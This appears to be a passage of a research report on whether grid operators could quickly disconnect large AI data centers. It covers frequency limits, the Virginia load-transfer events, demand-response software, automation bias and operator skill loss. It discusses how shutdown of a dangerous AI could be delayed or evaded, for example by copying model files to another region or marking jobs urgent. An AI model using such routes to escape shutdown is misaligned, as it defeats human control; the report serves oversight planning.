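Losing demand also raises the voltage nearby. Control rooms lower it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage, and switching on reactors, which reduce it.

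### How much demand Texas can lose at once

*PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) gives 3,200 MW as the most demand the Texas grid can lose before it risks frequency instability, and ERCOT has proposed making this a formal planning limit. The 2,600 MW threshold that ERCOT was using to study transmission upgrades in September 2025 is now out of date (ERCOT, 2025).

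ERCOT doesn't want the frequency to exceed 60.4 hertz after a loss of load, according to Grid Monitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025), a third-party account of a working group meeting. At higher frequencies, power plants may disconnect to avoid damage, which could turn the surplus of power into a shortage.

ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) explains how engineers first estimated the limit. They searched past operating data for the most difficult case and chose 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, when power plants and batteries had the least room to reduce their net output. Batteries provided only 582 MW of that room, and the study left out everything built since. The engineers also assumed that the lost customers stayed off the grid. Under easier conditions, the grid could lose more demand than the estimate. ERCOT was already extending the work to newer cases, so the growth in batteries probably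 explains part of the increase to 3,200 MW.

ERCOT set the limit because a single short circuit can make many data centers leave the grid together. Cheng (2026) identified four groups of large customers that could each drop between 5,438 and 5,957 MW after one fault, in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*. Those figures assume that every site uses its full approved capacity, and no group yet uses more than 3,200 MW. If one does, ERCOT may have to restrict that group's demand, according to ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026).

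A rule approved in May 2025 makes it easier to disconnect a large data center in stages. Huang explains that the rule applies only to large customers who submitted their connection studies from June 2025 onward, and bars them from using a layout in which one failure disconnects more than 1,000 MW. A new 2,000 MW campus would therefore need at least two separate connections, which a dispatcher could open at different times.

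### The Virginia events of 2024 and 2026

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and many of them have left the grid together at least three times without a dispatcher ordering them off. PJM lists transfers of about 1,500 MW each on July 10, 2024, and February 17, 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026.

The 2024 event began when a lightning arrestor, a device that protects lines from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic reclosing equipment tried to restore the line three times from each end. The initial failure and these attempts caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

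The UPS systems carried the computers through each dip, as their owners intended. But many data centers also count disturbances, and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. Most of the lasting loss of load came at the third dip. In all, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, and the frequency rose to 60.047 hertz before returning to normal in about four minutes. Operators switched off capacitor banks to bring the voltage down. NERC concluded that neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level.

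The July 2026 event was more than twice as large. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 MW moved to backup power at 7:56 a.m., the largest transfer PJM has seen. Dominion preliminarily attributes the event to a conductor that pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230,000-volt line. Badly tightened bolts had apparently caused the sleeve to overheat. The protection relays worked correctly and cleared each fault within two or three cycles of the alternating current.

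Dominion recorded a first loss of 2,970 MW. The voltage then rose, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Dominion puts the second loss 67 seconds after the first, but PJM's measurements show nearly the whole drop within the first minute, so the final report may change the timing. Some capacitor banks disconnected automatically, and operators had switched on two reactors by 7:59:55. Customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

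The table compares the 2024 and 2026 events with the largest loss of demand in Gravois (2025), in *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*.

| Event | Demand lost | Highest frequency | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Texas, December 7, 2022 | 1,560 MW | 60.235 Hz | 12 minutes 27 seconds |
| Northern Virginia, July 10, 2024 | About 1,500 MW | 60.047 Hz | About 4 minutes |
| Northern Virginia, July 22, 2026 | About 3,800 MW | 60.092 Hz | Within 9 minutes |

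The recovery times for 2022 and 2024 are how long the frequency took to recover. The 2026 figure is how long PJM took to bring its balance of supply and demand back within its limit, for which the rules allow 30 minutes.

Losing about 1,500 MW of load moved the frequency five times as far in Texas as in Virginia. Virginia belongs to a grid that covers most of eastern North America, so many more generators share the disturbance. Data centers also played a smaller part in the Texas event, where oil and gas sites accounted for the largest part of the loss and ten large electronic loads for only 162 MW. But the event shows that the Texas grid can recover from the sudden loss of a very large campus.

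The 2026 loss would have exceeded ERCOT's limit of 3,200 MW if it had happened all at once in Texas. On the eastern grid, where PJM was serving about 100,000 MW at the time, it came without warning and caused a manageable disturbance. Voltage was the more immediate problem, and it would also matter in a deliberate disconnection. Opening the breakers on one large site could raise the voltage enough to cause neighboring sites to disconnect too, so the control room would need to adjust the capacitor banks first.

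Regulators want data centers to stay connected through brief faults. PJM reported that Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its Operating Committee, said of the July event, "we feel they are disconnecting too early". The first NERC standards for computing loads, due by the end of 2026, won't set minimum requirements for staying connected. Wharton expects those requirements in 2027. They would reduce accidental disconnections without affecting a utility's ability to open a breaker.

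### How a data center ramps down

Emerald AI, an American company, makes software called Conductor that lowers a data center's power use when the grid is short of supply. Conductor selects which jobs to slow or postpone based on a signal from the grid, measurements of the power each group of computers is using, and a list of the jobs they are running.

AI work is well suited to this because much of it can wait. A company training a model can limit the power of its processors, give the job fewer of them, or save its progress and pause. It can also move some work to a data center in another region. A chatbot answering customers can't be slowed down nearly as much.

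Suppose a 200 MW campus receives a request to cut its power use by 50 MW. It uses 40 MW for a customer service that must not slow down, 100 MW to train a model and 60 MW to process documents that nobody needs until tomorrow. The software could save 30 MW by pausing half of the document work and another 20 MW by limiting the power of the training processors, without affecting the customer service.

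Emerald AI tested its Conductor software in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2025, on a cluster of 256 AI processors in a commercial data center. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports that Conductor cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours at times of peak demand. Jobs were labeled with the delay their users could accept, and the software kept within those limits. Conductor needed no new hardware or batteries.

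*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), which Emerald AI wrote with EPRI, National Grid, Nvidia and Oracle, describes a later trial on a 130-kilowatt cluster. The software cut power use quickly, held reductions for long periods and shifted work in response to the carbon emissions of the power supply, while protecting priority jobs.

These trials are good evidence that software can reduce the power of a real AI cluster on request, but weaker evidence about a whole campus, since a 75 MW site uses nearly 580 times as much power as the second cluster. The company that makes the software helped run and report both trials. Neither paper presents the software as a way to stop computing altogether, and a 25% cut at a 200 MW campus would leave it drawing 150 MW.

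A more basic problem is that Conductor protects the jobs its users have marked as urgent, and a dangerous AI system that someone wants to stop might be one of them. Moving a job to another region also lowers one site's power use without stopping the AI.

### Who passes on the request, and who can refuse

A grid operator normally has no direct control over a data center's computers. In Texas, the grid operator, ERCOT, sends its instructions through a qualified scheduling entity, a company that exchanges schedules and dispatch messages with ERCOT on a customer's behalf. ERCOT (2026) describes a voluntary program in which customers would reduce demand within 30 minutes, before an emergency begins. In June 2026, ERCOT was still waiting for the necessary software.

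The scheduling company passes the instruction to the data center, where staff or software such as Conductor decide how to meet it. The software then sends commands to the program that assigns jobs to processors. A fault at any of these steps could prevent the reduction.

Each company involved could also refuse. The data center's owner might accept a financial penalty to finish a valuable training run. An AI company renting the computers might have a contract that guarantees its power, or might mark all its jobs as urgent beforehand. PJM's proposed services would suspend a customer only after it had failed to follow an instruction.

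The control room does not have to depend on a data center's software to cut its demand. A dispatcher can telephone the site, and its staff can shut down computers by hand or move the building onto its generators one UPS at a time. A large UPS serves only 2 to 5 MW, so the transfer could be smooth. It would bring the site's grid demand to zero while the computing continued.

### Disconnecting many sites

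One data center of ordinary size can be disconnected without a ramp. On the Texas grid in Kang's main case, losing 200 MW of load would raise the frequency at only 0.03 hertz per second. But if the Texas authorities disconnected twelve data centers of 500 MW each by opening all the breakers at once, the grid would lose 6,000 MW of load, almost twice ERCOT's limit, and the frequency would rise at 0.90 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would pass 60.4 hertz in less than half a second, and governors need a second or two to respond.

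A ramp avoids that shock. If all twelve sites reduced their load steadily over 30 minutes, demand would fall by 200 MW a minute, and power plants could lower their output to match. This is the strongest argument for a planned ramp, but it works only if every site cooperates.

Dispatchers could avoid the shock without the data center's cooperation by opening the breakers in sequence. According to Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in the ERCOT region, the grid must be able to respond with at least 412 MW for each 0.1 hertz of frequency change and recover its balance within 15 minutes. Regulators set these requirements mainly for the loss of power plants, so they are only a rough guide to planning how to disconnect customers.

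At that minimum response, disconnecting 1,000 MW would raise the frequency by about 0.24 hertz once the governors had acted. If the dispatchers waited 15 minutes between steps, they could disconnect two sites at a time, starting at 10:00 and finishing at 11:15. The table compares this step size with others, using 201,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy.

| Sites per step | Demand per step | Steps | Frequency rise per step | Initial rate | Last step |
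|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 MW | 12 | 0.12 Hz | 0.07 Hz per second | After 165 minutes |
| 2 | 1,000 MW | 6 | 0.24 Hz | 0.15 Hz per second | After 75 minutes |
| 3 | 1,500 MW | 4 | 0.36 Hz | 0.22 Hz per second | After 45 minutes |

Cutting load in steps of 1,500 MW would leave little margin below 60.4 hertz, because the frequency briefly peaks above the level where it settles. The real grid may do better than the minimum. In December 2022, losing 1,560 MW of load raised the frequency by about 0.24 hertz, and it recovered in less than 15 minutes.

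Before the first step, the control room would need power plants that could lower their output by 6,000 MW in total, or batteries ready to charge. On a windy spring night, it might also have to cut wind farm output. It would also adjust the voltage near each site before opening the breakers. If the frequency had not recovered after 15 minutes, the dispatchers could wait longer before the next step.

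Adding a software ramp to this plan might save little time. If the twelve sites first cut their demand by 25% over 15 minutes, as a cluster did in Phoenix, 4,500 MW would remain. Disconnecting that about 1,000 MW at a time would take four or five steps, so the last breaker would open after 60 to 75 minutes. A ramp saves much more time if the sites agree to take all their demand off the grid.

Operators on the eastern grid could disconnect data centers in much larger steps. PJM recovered within nine minutes from losing 3,800 MW without warning, which suggests that it could disconnect 6,000 MW in two steps if it prepared for the change in voltage. The argument that operators need the data centers' cooperation is therefore weaker there.

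The number of breakers could be a greater obstacle than the frequency. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) shows that the 2024 loss in Virginia came from about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, each losing between 2 and 85 MW. If each connection point had two incoming lines, a dispatcher would have to open about 120 breakers to cut off the same sites. At 30 seconds each, this would take about an hour, though several dispatchers could divide the work. The smallest sites might also share a line with other customers.

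Restoring the sites requires similar care, because thousands of megawatts of demand returning at once would cause a sudden shortage. NERC advises utilities to agree in advance on how quickly large customers may reconnect.

Disconnecting data centers in sequence also warns the owners of those still connected. In the Texas example, the owners of the last two would have 75 minutes after the first disconnection to start their generators, copy an AI system's files to another region or ask a court to intervene. A planned ramp gives every owner the same chance, because the operator has to notify them all before it begins.

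## Can operators still overrule or replace the software they rely on?

Every disconnection described so far depends on people in the control room understanding the situation and being able to act on it. As they rely on more software, they need the ability to notice when it is wrong and reject its advice, and the separate ability to do the work themselves when it stops.

Suppose advisory software suggests relieving an overloaded line by disconnecting a 200 MW data center at the sending end, which would push more power onto the line. An operator who spots the mistake can ignore the suggestion. If the software crashes, the operator needs much more knowledge, because they have to work out which customer to disconnect.

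Operators can very probably still disconnect a single data center without advisory software. The evidence is less reassuring about related tasks, such as judging whether the grid can withstand the loss and balancing supply and demand afterwards.

### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads people to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, or to do the wrong thing because the software recommended it.

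In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flight task with instruments that were always right. When an automated aid failed to mention an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time.

Wrong suggestions from software also mislead experienced people, though less often. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and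 20%.

Requiring a person to approve each action doesn't solve this. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that automation bias can occur even when a person keeps formal authority.

Software that sometimes misleads people can still help them overall. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 medical providers worked through 12 written emergency cases, some with AI support and some without. The researchers warned them that the software could make mistakes but didn't say how often. The providers were more likely to decide correctly with AI information and recommendations than without AI support.

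A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose an operator makes the right decision 80% of the time alone, 95% of the time with correct advice and 40% of the time with wrong advice. If the advice is correct a fraction *a* of the time, the software helps overall when:

95a + 40(1 − a) > 80

The software's advice has to be correct more than about 73% of the time to improve the operator's decisions. If it is correct 90% of the time, the operator decides correctly in 89.5% of cases, a clear improvement. But when the advice is wrong, the operator is only half as likely to be right as without it. Deliberately disconnecting a 1,000 MW campus would be unlike almost anything in the software's records, so advice about it is more likely than usual to be wrong.

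Showing operators the evidence behind a recommendation may help. In the experiment in *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, people making a high-stakes decision with an AI recommender performed better when they could see the relevant information it was using, and they were less likely to rely on it when they shouldn't have. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, warn that complicated explanations can have the opposite effect, because overloaded people take shortcuts and accept the answer. A dispatcher with five minutes to act would probably do better with two or three measurements than with a page of reasoning.

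TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, uses an AI-based tool called GridOptions that offers operators several ways to relieve an overload, with evidence for and against each. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, expect this to limit both excessive trust and excessive distrust. They studied how to design such tools and did not measure how often operators choose a bad option.

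That measurement is missing for control rooms generally. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes the use of AI decision support in transmission control rooms as still at an early stage, so there are few users to study. Nobody appears to have published a simulator experiment in 2025 or 2026 measuring how often trained control room staff accept wrong AI advice. The Greek researchers' planned study with people could provide some of this evidence.

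### Losing track while the software works

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a founding paper on the subject, explained that operators who only monitor a process find it hard to take over because they know less about it than operators who control it. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

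Operators who control a process by hand also keep its current state in mind, along with what they expect to happen next. Bainbridge noted that they might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this understanding. An operator who had only been monitoring could still open the breakers within PJM's 5-minute limit, but would know much less about the consequences.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* cites a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris for the idea that people lose awareness and manual skills when they leave the work to a machine. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on coded rules. When the program failed, those who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide. People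 lost less awareness when they kept some control over the task.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a later experiment in which 30 people did a simulated task while software took over different parts of it. In normal conditions, they performed best when the software carried out the actions, but they recovered worse from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. This supports the current arrangement in most control rooms, where software advises and a person acts. But the study was small and used a laboratory task, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the results of research on degrees of automation as somewhat mixed.

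Better software might also make operators more dependent on it. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed TenneT's control room and found operators gathering information from many scattered tools. TenneT's long-term plan is to combine these in a single AI-enabled interface, which could become the only one operators use to manage the grid. That should make it easier to follow events, but if the interface failed, operators would lose access to all of this information at once unless they kept a separate way to reach SCADA.

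### Losing skill through disuse

Bainbridge also argued that skills decay without practice. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only monitored for years may have become inexperienced again, and usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often.

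She was especially concerned about the next generation of operators. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, but their successors have not. French grid researchers now describe a similar training problem, in which experienced operators have growing workloads and little time to teach newcomers. Picault and Goubet hope AI assistants can help by letting trainees explore the grid through simulations without first learning every program. But a trainee who learned only to ask the assistant questions might struggle without it.

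The best-known measurement of skill loss after AI assistance comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported on four Polish centers that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared 795 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

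The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so another change at the centers, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the drop. Even so, the result suggests that experts can get worse at a task within months of sharing it with software.

The result applies best to work that operators do continuously, such as balancing supply and demand. A doctor looks for growths many times a day, and the AI took over part of that practice. A utility dispatcher might never disconnect a large data center in a career, so there is no daily practice for software to replace. That skill depends on training exercises and on routine switching, which uses the same screens and telephone procedures. The size of the drop, about a fifth, doesn't carry over, because finding growths on video is a very different task from managing a grid.

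### What control room operators say

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports a questionnaire study of 15 operators at Nordic grid companies. The operators consider automation essential as wind and solar power make the grid less predictable, but they worry about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they will need. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis that appears to use the same 15 responses, gives more detail.

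All 15 expected highly automated tools to become more common, and 12 thought these tools would make their work more efficient. Nine were optimistic about them, but nine were dissatisfied with the tools they already had, and only four were satisfied. Some complained of bugs, poor training and tools that companies introduced before finishing them. One analyst wondered whether staff would keep their manual procedures fresh or "forget how to do it without automation".

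A sample of 15 operators can show which worries exist, but it gives little evidence of how common they are. Even if the 15 had been chosen at random, finding nine optimists would be consistent with anywhere from about 36% to 80% of all Nordic operators being optimistic. They weren't chosen at random. A contact person at each company was supposed to pass the questionnaire on, some never replied, and the companies don't disclose how many operators they employ. The study collected opinions and didn't test whether anyone could run the grid by hand.

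The answers suggest that balancing jobs are changing more than switching jobs. Balancing engineers described more stressful work and the arrival of automation. Switching engineers, who would open the breakers in a disconnection, reported no change in their tasks over the previous five years.

Even operators who have kept their skills might not have time to balance the grid without their software. Nordic grid companies used to arrange many of their reserves by telephone, in a market with one-hour periods. Moving to 15-minute periods raises the number of periods from 24 to 96 a day, and one balancing engineer said that staff couldn't do the same work by hand every 15 minutes.

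Svensson also interviewed 18 specialists from nuclear, hydroelectric and transmission control rooms and related fields. A transmission specialist pointed out that operators now learn much of the job by making decisions during ordinary shifts. If software makes those decisions, companies will have to replace that learning with separate training.

### The alarms that stopped in 2003

Bainbridge asked in 1983 who would notice if an alarm system stopped working. On August 14, 2003, grid operators in Ohio took nearly an hour and a half to notice that their alarm system had failed.

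Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy stopped issuing alarms. The operators got no notice that it had failed. The server running the software failed at 2:41 and its backup at 2:54. Technical staff restarted the equipment but didn't check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three 345,000-volt lines failed after sagging into trees. Other companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and doubted the reports. At about 3:42, they began to recognize that their system was faulty. Another major line failed just before 4:06, and the cascade that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada within minutes.

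An analyst at the regional reliability coordinator had switched off the automatic timer that ran the state estimator every five minutes to correct an error, then forgot to switch it back on. The coordinator's staff, who might have warned FirstEnergy, were therefore also working without a reliable picture of the grid.

The joint US and Canadian investigation concluded that shedding 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 would have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy's staff had the authority to cut load, but they didn't know in time that they needed to. The failure didn't involve machine learning, but it shows that software can mislead people by giving no warning.

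The same silent failure would interfere less with a disconnection order from outside the control room, because a dispatcher told to disconnect a named campus doesn't need an alarm to discover the problem. The failure would matter more afterwards, when the dispatcher had to know whether another line was overloading.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, a cyberattack on three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies opened breakers at about 30 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies could no longer rely on their remote controls, so they sent crews to close the breakers by hand. They restored power within one to six hours, but their control systems took months to recover fully.

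This is strong evidence that people can run local grids without the usual software. But the companies needed enough crews who knew the equipment. Ukrainian staff were used to manual operation, and a utility that had cut its field staff after automating its substations might take much longer.

Disconnecting data centers by hand would take the same skills. One campus might need a crew at one or two substations. Disconnecting the group of data centers that dropped off the Virginia grid in July 2024 would mean visiting 25 to 30 substations, about as many as in Ukraine. One to six hours is a reasonable first guess for that job, though the Virginia equipment operates at higher voltages and crews would be opening breakers rather than restoring customers.

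### Training and skepticism

American control rooms have some protection against these problems. NERC requires operators to pass an exam before they run the transmission grid and to keep their certification through continuing education. Depending on their role, operators have typically needed 140 to 200 hours of approved training every three years, including 30 hours of simulations.

Their backgrounds help too. According to Anderson and colleagues, American operators generally come from field work on line and substation crews, or from running reactors and power systems on military ships. They tend to think about the physical equipment and check their screens against rules of thumb. For example, an operator who sees no power flowing on a line will ask whether its breaker is really open. They are also skeptical of new technology and expect it to be extremely consistent.

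Operators act on this skepticism. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to stay for the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. In Great Britain, battery owners have complained for years that control room engineers pass over cheaper batteries in favor of large power plants. One reason is that one large plant is quicker to instruct than dozens of small units. These examples suggest that operators will set aside software or price rankings when they find a simpler way to work.

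Distrust is also risky. Ahmed and colleagues note that people may reject an accurate system after seeing it make one mistake. Ignoring a good warning leaves the grid exposed, just as accepting a bad recommendation does. Skepticism tends to weaken as a tool proves reliable, so operators who reject today's buggy software may trust its successor too much.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing ways to measure how well operators think through a problem. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes simulator sessions with four utilities in the laboratory's research control room. The trainer periodically asked the operators what had changed, what it meant and what would happen next, and rated their answers from 1 to 5. The laboratory is developing a 12-hour course in critical thinking and also plans to train operators to judge when AI output is reliable.

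The new course will compare the displays that an operator opens after an event with an ideal sequence, using two scores:

content accuracy = steps in both sequences / (steps in both + extra steps + missing steps)

order accuracy = longest run of shared steps in the right order / number of shared steps

The "run" can skip over other steps. Suppose the ideal sequence after losing a campus is the alarm list, the grid diagram, the line flows and the generation display. An operator opens the grid diagram, the alarm list, the line flows and a weather map. Three steps match, one is extra and one is missing, so content accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. Two of the three shared steps are in the right order, so order accuracy is 67%.

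If operators did the same exercise with and without their advisory software, the difference in scores would show how much they depended on it. The laboratory could also repeat the test a year after a utility introduced a new tool, to see whether operators' unaided scores had fallen. That would be much better evidence about skill loss than a questionnaire or a study of doctors.

### The skills a disconnection order needs

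The table separates the tasks in a disconnection and judges how exposed each one is to the problems described above.

| Task | What it depends on | Risk from greater use of software |
|---|---|---|
| Receive and confirm the order | Telephone and a standard procedure | Low, since staff use the procedure routinely |
| Open the breakers remotely | SCADA and routine switching | Low, and Nordic switching engineers reported no change |
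| Confirm that the site is off | Comparing breaker positions with power flows | Moderate if software hides conflicting readings |
| Open the breakers on site | Field crews who know the substation | Depends mainly on staffing |
| Judge whether the grid can withstand the loss | Power flow software and experience | High, since people can't do the full calculation by hand |
| Balance the grid afterwards | Automatic generation control and dispatch software | High for a large campus |

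Operators already depend on conventional software to judge the effect of losing a large customer. Anderson and colleagues explain that experienced operators can usually predict the direction of a change, such as whether voltage will rise, but that its size is very difficult to estimate in unusual conditions. Machine learning tools would add to this dependence. Most utilities run their reliability assessment more often than the rules require, so staff usually have time to fix the software if it fails to produce a result.

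Bainbridge observed that a failure of automation is easier to handle when the process can be shut down simply and cheaply. It is much harder to handle when the process must be kept stable, like an aircraft in flight. Disconnecting a data center shuts it down, but the rest of the grid has to keep running, as the aircraft does.

Disconnecting a 75 MW site involves only the easy part, because ordinary frequency control can absorb the loss. A 1,000 MW campus involves both the easy and the hard part, and operators would need an up-to-date picture of the grid before opening the breakers. Bainbridge's operators spent 15 to 30 minutes preparing for a shift, and that much time would help here. If the order allowed it, operators could check the line flows, arrange for power plants to reduce output and confirm that their alarms were working.

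## When would an ordered disconnection become slow, contested or dependent on AI?

Operators who are ready to disconnect a campus can still fail because they run out of time, someone refuses to cooperate, or a step requires software that is no longer available. A utility could test its own procedures separately for each of these failures.

### Three tests

An order is slow if it takes longer than the time available. When operators disconnect several sites in groups and wait for the grid to recover after each group, the total is:

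time needed = passing on the order + study and preparation + (groups − 1) × wait + final switching

An order is contested if someone whose agreement it needs can refuse, or if someone can persuade a court to stop it. To check this, a utility can list everyone who has to agree and ask what would happen if any one of them refused. An owner's right to claim compensation afterwards doesn't by itself make the order contested.

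A step in an ordered disconnection depends on AI if, without the AI, the remaining staff and conventional software can't complete it in time. A utility can check this by running an exercise with its machine learning tools switched off. The state estimator and automatic generation control are conventional programs, so relying on them doesn't make a step dependent on AI. A step can be dependent even if it works perfectly every day with the AI running.

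### Four stages of automation

The results of these tests change as control rooms hand more work to software. At the advice stage, the software makes suggestions and the operator decides. At the default stage, operators follow the recommendation unless they can justify doing something else. At the veto stage, the software acts unless somebody stops it in time. At the reliance stage, people can no longer run the grid without the software.

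*Generative AI for Grid Operations*, by Ben Kroposki, who directs a power systems center at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, includes a mock-up of an alarm tool at the advice stage. The tool detects falling frequency and overloaded lines and offers to rerun the power flow study or change the output of power plants, and the operator answers yes or no to each proposal. This is close to the default stage, since accepting takes one keystroke and the operator has to think of any alternative unaided. Kroposki's list of future control room functions includes more automation, "especially in emergency condition", which points toward the veto stage.

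No published account describes a transmission control room at the veto or reliance stage for machine learning. The judgments below about how each stage would affect a disconnection order are therefore inferences, and the last column of each table distinguishes them from published facts.

### Cutting one 1,000 MW campus

Suppose officials order a utility to disconnect a 1,000 MW campus within 30 minutes because of a danger unrelated to the grid. PJM allows the same 30 minutes for shedding load to protect a regional limit. Passing on the order might take 5 minutes, and studying the effect of losing the load and preparing the power plants might take another 10. PJM allows 5 minutes for the switching. That totals 20 minutes, leaving 10 to spare.

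At the advice stage, an ordered disconnection is neither slow nor dependent on AI. It is already contested, though, because the utility's lawyers may doubt the officials' authority and the owner can ask a judge to intervene. An order to protect the grid from an overload would avoid most of these legal problems.

The default stage adds a new delay. Suppose the software recommends asking the campus to reduce its demand gradually, and the company requires a supervisor to approve any departure from its recommendations. An order to disconnect the campus instead would miss its deadline if the approval took more than 10 minutes.

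The software could also give the utility a reason to refuse, because the reliability standards excuse it from following unsafe instructions. If the utility's own software rated the disconnection unsafe, a cautious manager could cite that rating, and the data center owner's lawyers could show it to a judge. Even if the rating were wrong, the dispatcher would have only minutes to prove it.

At the veto stage, the software changes power plant output by itself. The dispatcher has to enter the planned loss of load in advance, then watch what the software does. If it acts every five minutes and each action takes two minutes to check, checking takes 24 minutes of every hour. A dispatcher who stops checking no longer has a meaningful veto.

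| Step | Advice | Default | Veto | Reliance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the order accepted | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested | Current law, with later stages inferred |
| Study the loss and prepare | Passes | Slow if approval takes over 10 minutes; contested if software rates it unsafe | Same as default | Dependent | Inference from PJM's time limits |
| Open the breakers and confirm | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | PJM's 5-minute allowance, with later stages inferred |
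| Balance the grid afterward | Passes | Passes | Dependent if conventional dispatch software is gone | Dependent | Inference |

Operators can open the breakers through SCADA at every stage, without machine learning. The other steps come to depend on machine learning at the reliance stage, almost by definition. Operators could still carry out the order while the software was working, using it to study the loss of the campus and rebalance the grid, just as they use conventional software now. The dependence matters if the software is unavailable when the order arrives, perhaps because of a fault or because its supplier has withdrawn it for repairs.

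### Cutting ten sites in an hour

Suppose officials want ten data centers of 500 MW each, served by three utilities, off the grid within an hour. The 5,000 MW total is too much for Texas to lose at once, so operators there would have to disconnect the sites in groups. The table uses the same times as before for passing on the order, preparing and switching.

| Grid and size of group | Groups | Wait between groups | Time needed |
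|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, two sites (1,000 MW) | 5 | 15 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Texas, three sites (1,500 MW) | 4 | 15 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Texas, three sites, faster recovery | 4 | 12.5 minutes | About 57 minutes |
| Eastern grid, five sites (2,500 MW) | 2 | 15 minutes | 35 minutes |

The order is therefore slow in Texas under most of these assumptions, even with no machine learning in the control room. The 12.5-minute wait matches the time the Texas frequency took to recover from the loss of 1,560 MW in December 2022. Meeting the deadline with that wait assumes the grid could recover that quickly three times in a row while the frequency came close to its ceiling. On the eastern grid, the same order would be complete 25 minutes before the deadline.

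Approvals at the default stage could use up those 25 minutes. If each utility's supervisor in turn had to approve a departure from the software's recommendation, the order would be late once the approvals averaged more than about 8 minutes. Simultaneous approvals would avoid most of the delay, but the utilities would have to agree to them beforehand. Texas would have at most about 3 minutes to spare, so almost any approval would make the order late.

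| Step | Advice | Default | Veto | Reliance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get three utilities to accept the order | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested | Current law, with later stages inferred |
| Study the sequence and prepare | Passes | Slow if approvals come one after another | Same as default | Dependent | Inference |
| Balance the grid between groups | Slow in Texas, passes in the east | Same as advice | Also dependent if conventional dispatch software is gone | Slow in Texas, dependent in both | Calculation from published grid data, with later stages inferred |
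| Open the breakers and confirm | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | PJM's 5-minute allowance, with later stages inferred |

Refusal is also more likely because there are three utilities, each with its own lawyers and regulators. If one refuses, the others can still act, but part of the computing stays on the grid. The utilities might also be in different regions with different rules. Six regional grid operators have filed separate proposals for large customers, and Holland & Knight reports that the proposals differ most on cost, curtailment and whether a project must bring its own power supply. Comment periods on the proposals were still open at the start of December 2026.

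Balancing is the step most likely to become dependent on AI early. An operator has about 15 minutes between groups to lower the output of many plants and batteries without overloading any lines. Conventional dispatch software does this today. If a company replaced it with a learned system and stopped maintaining the old program, staff would have to call the plants one by one whenever the learned system failed.

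### How authority could erode without a hostile act

Control rooms could reach the reliance stage through a series of decisions that each made sense at the time. The people in charge would keep their legal authority to disconnect a data center, but using it would become harder and more expensive.

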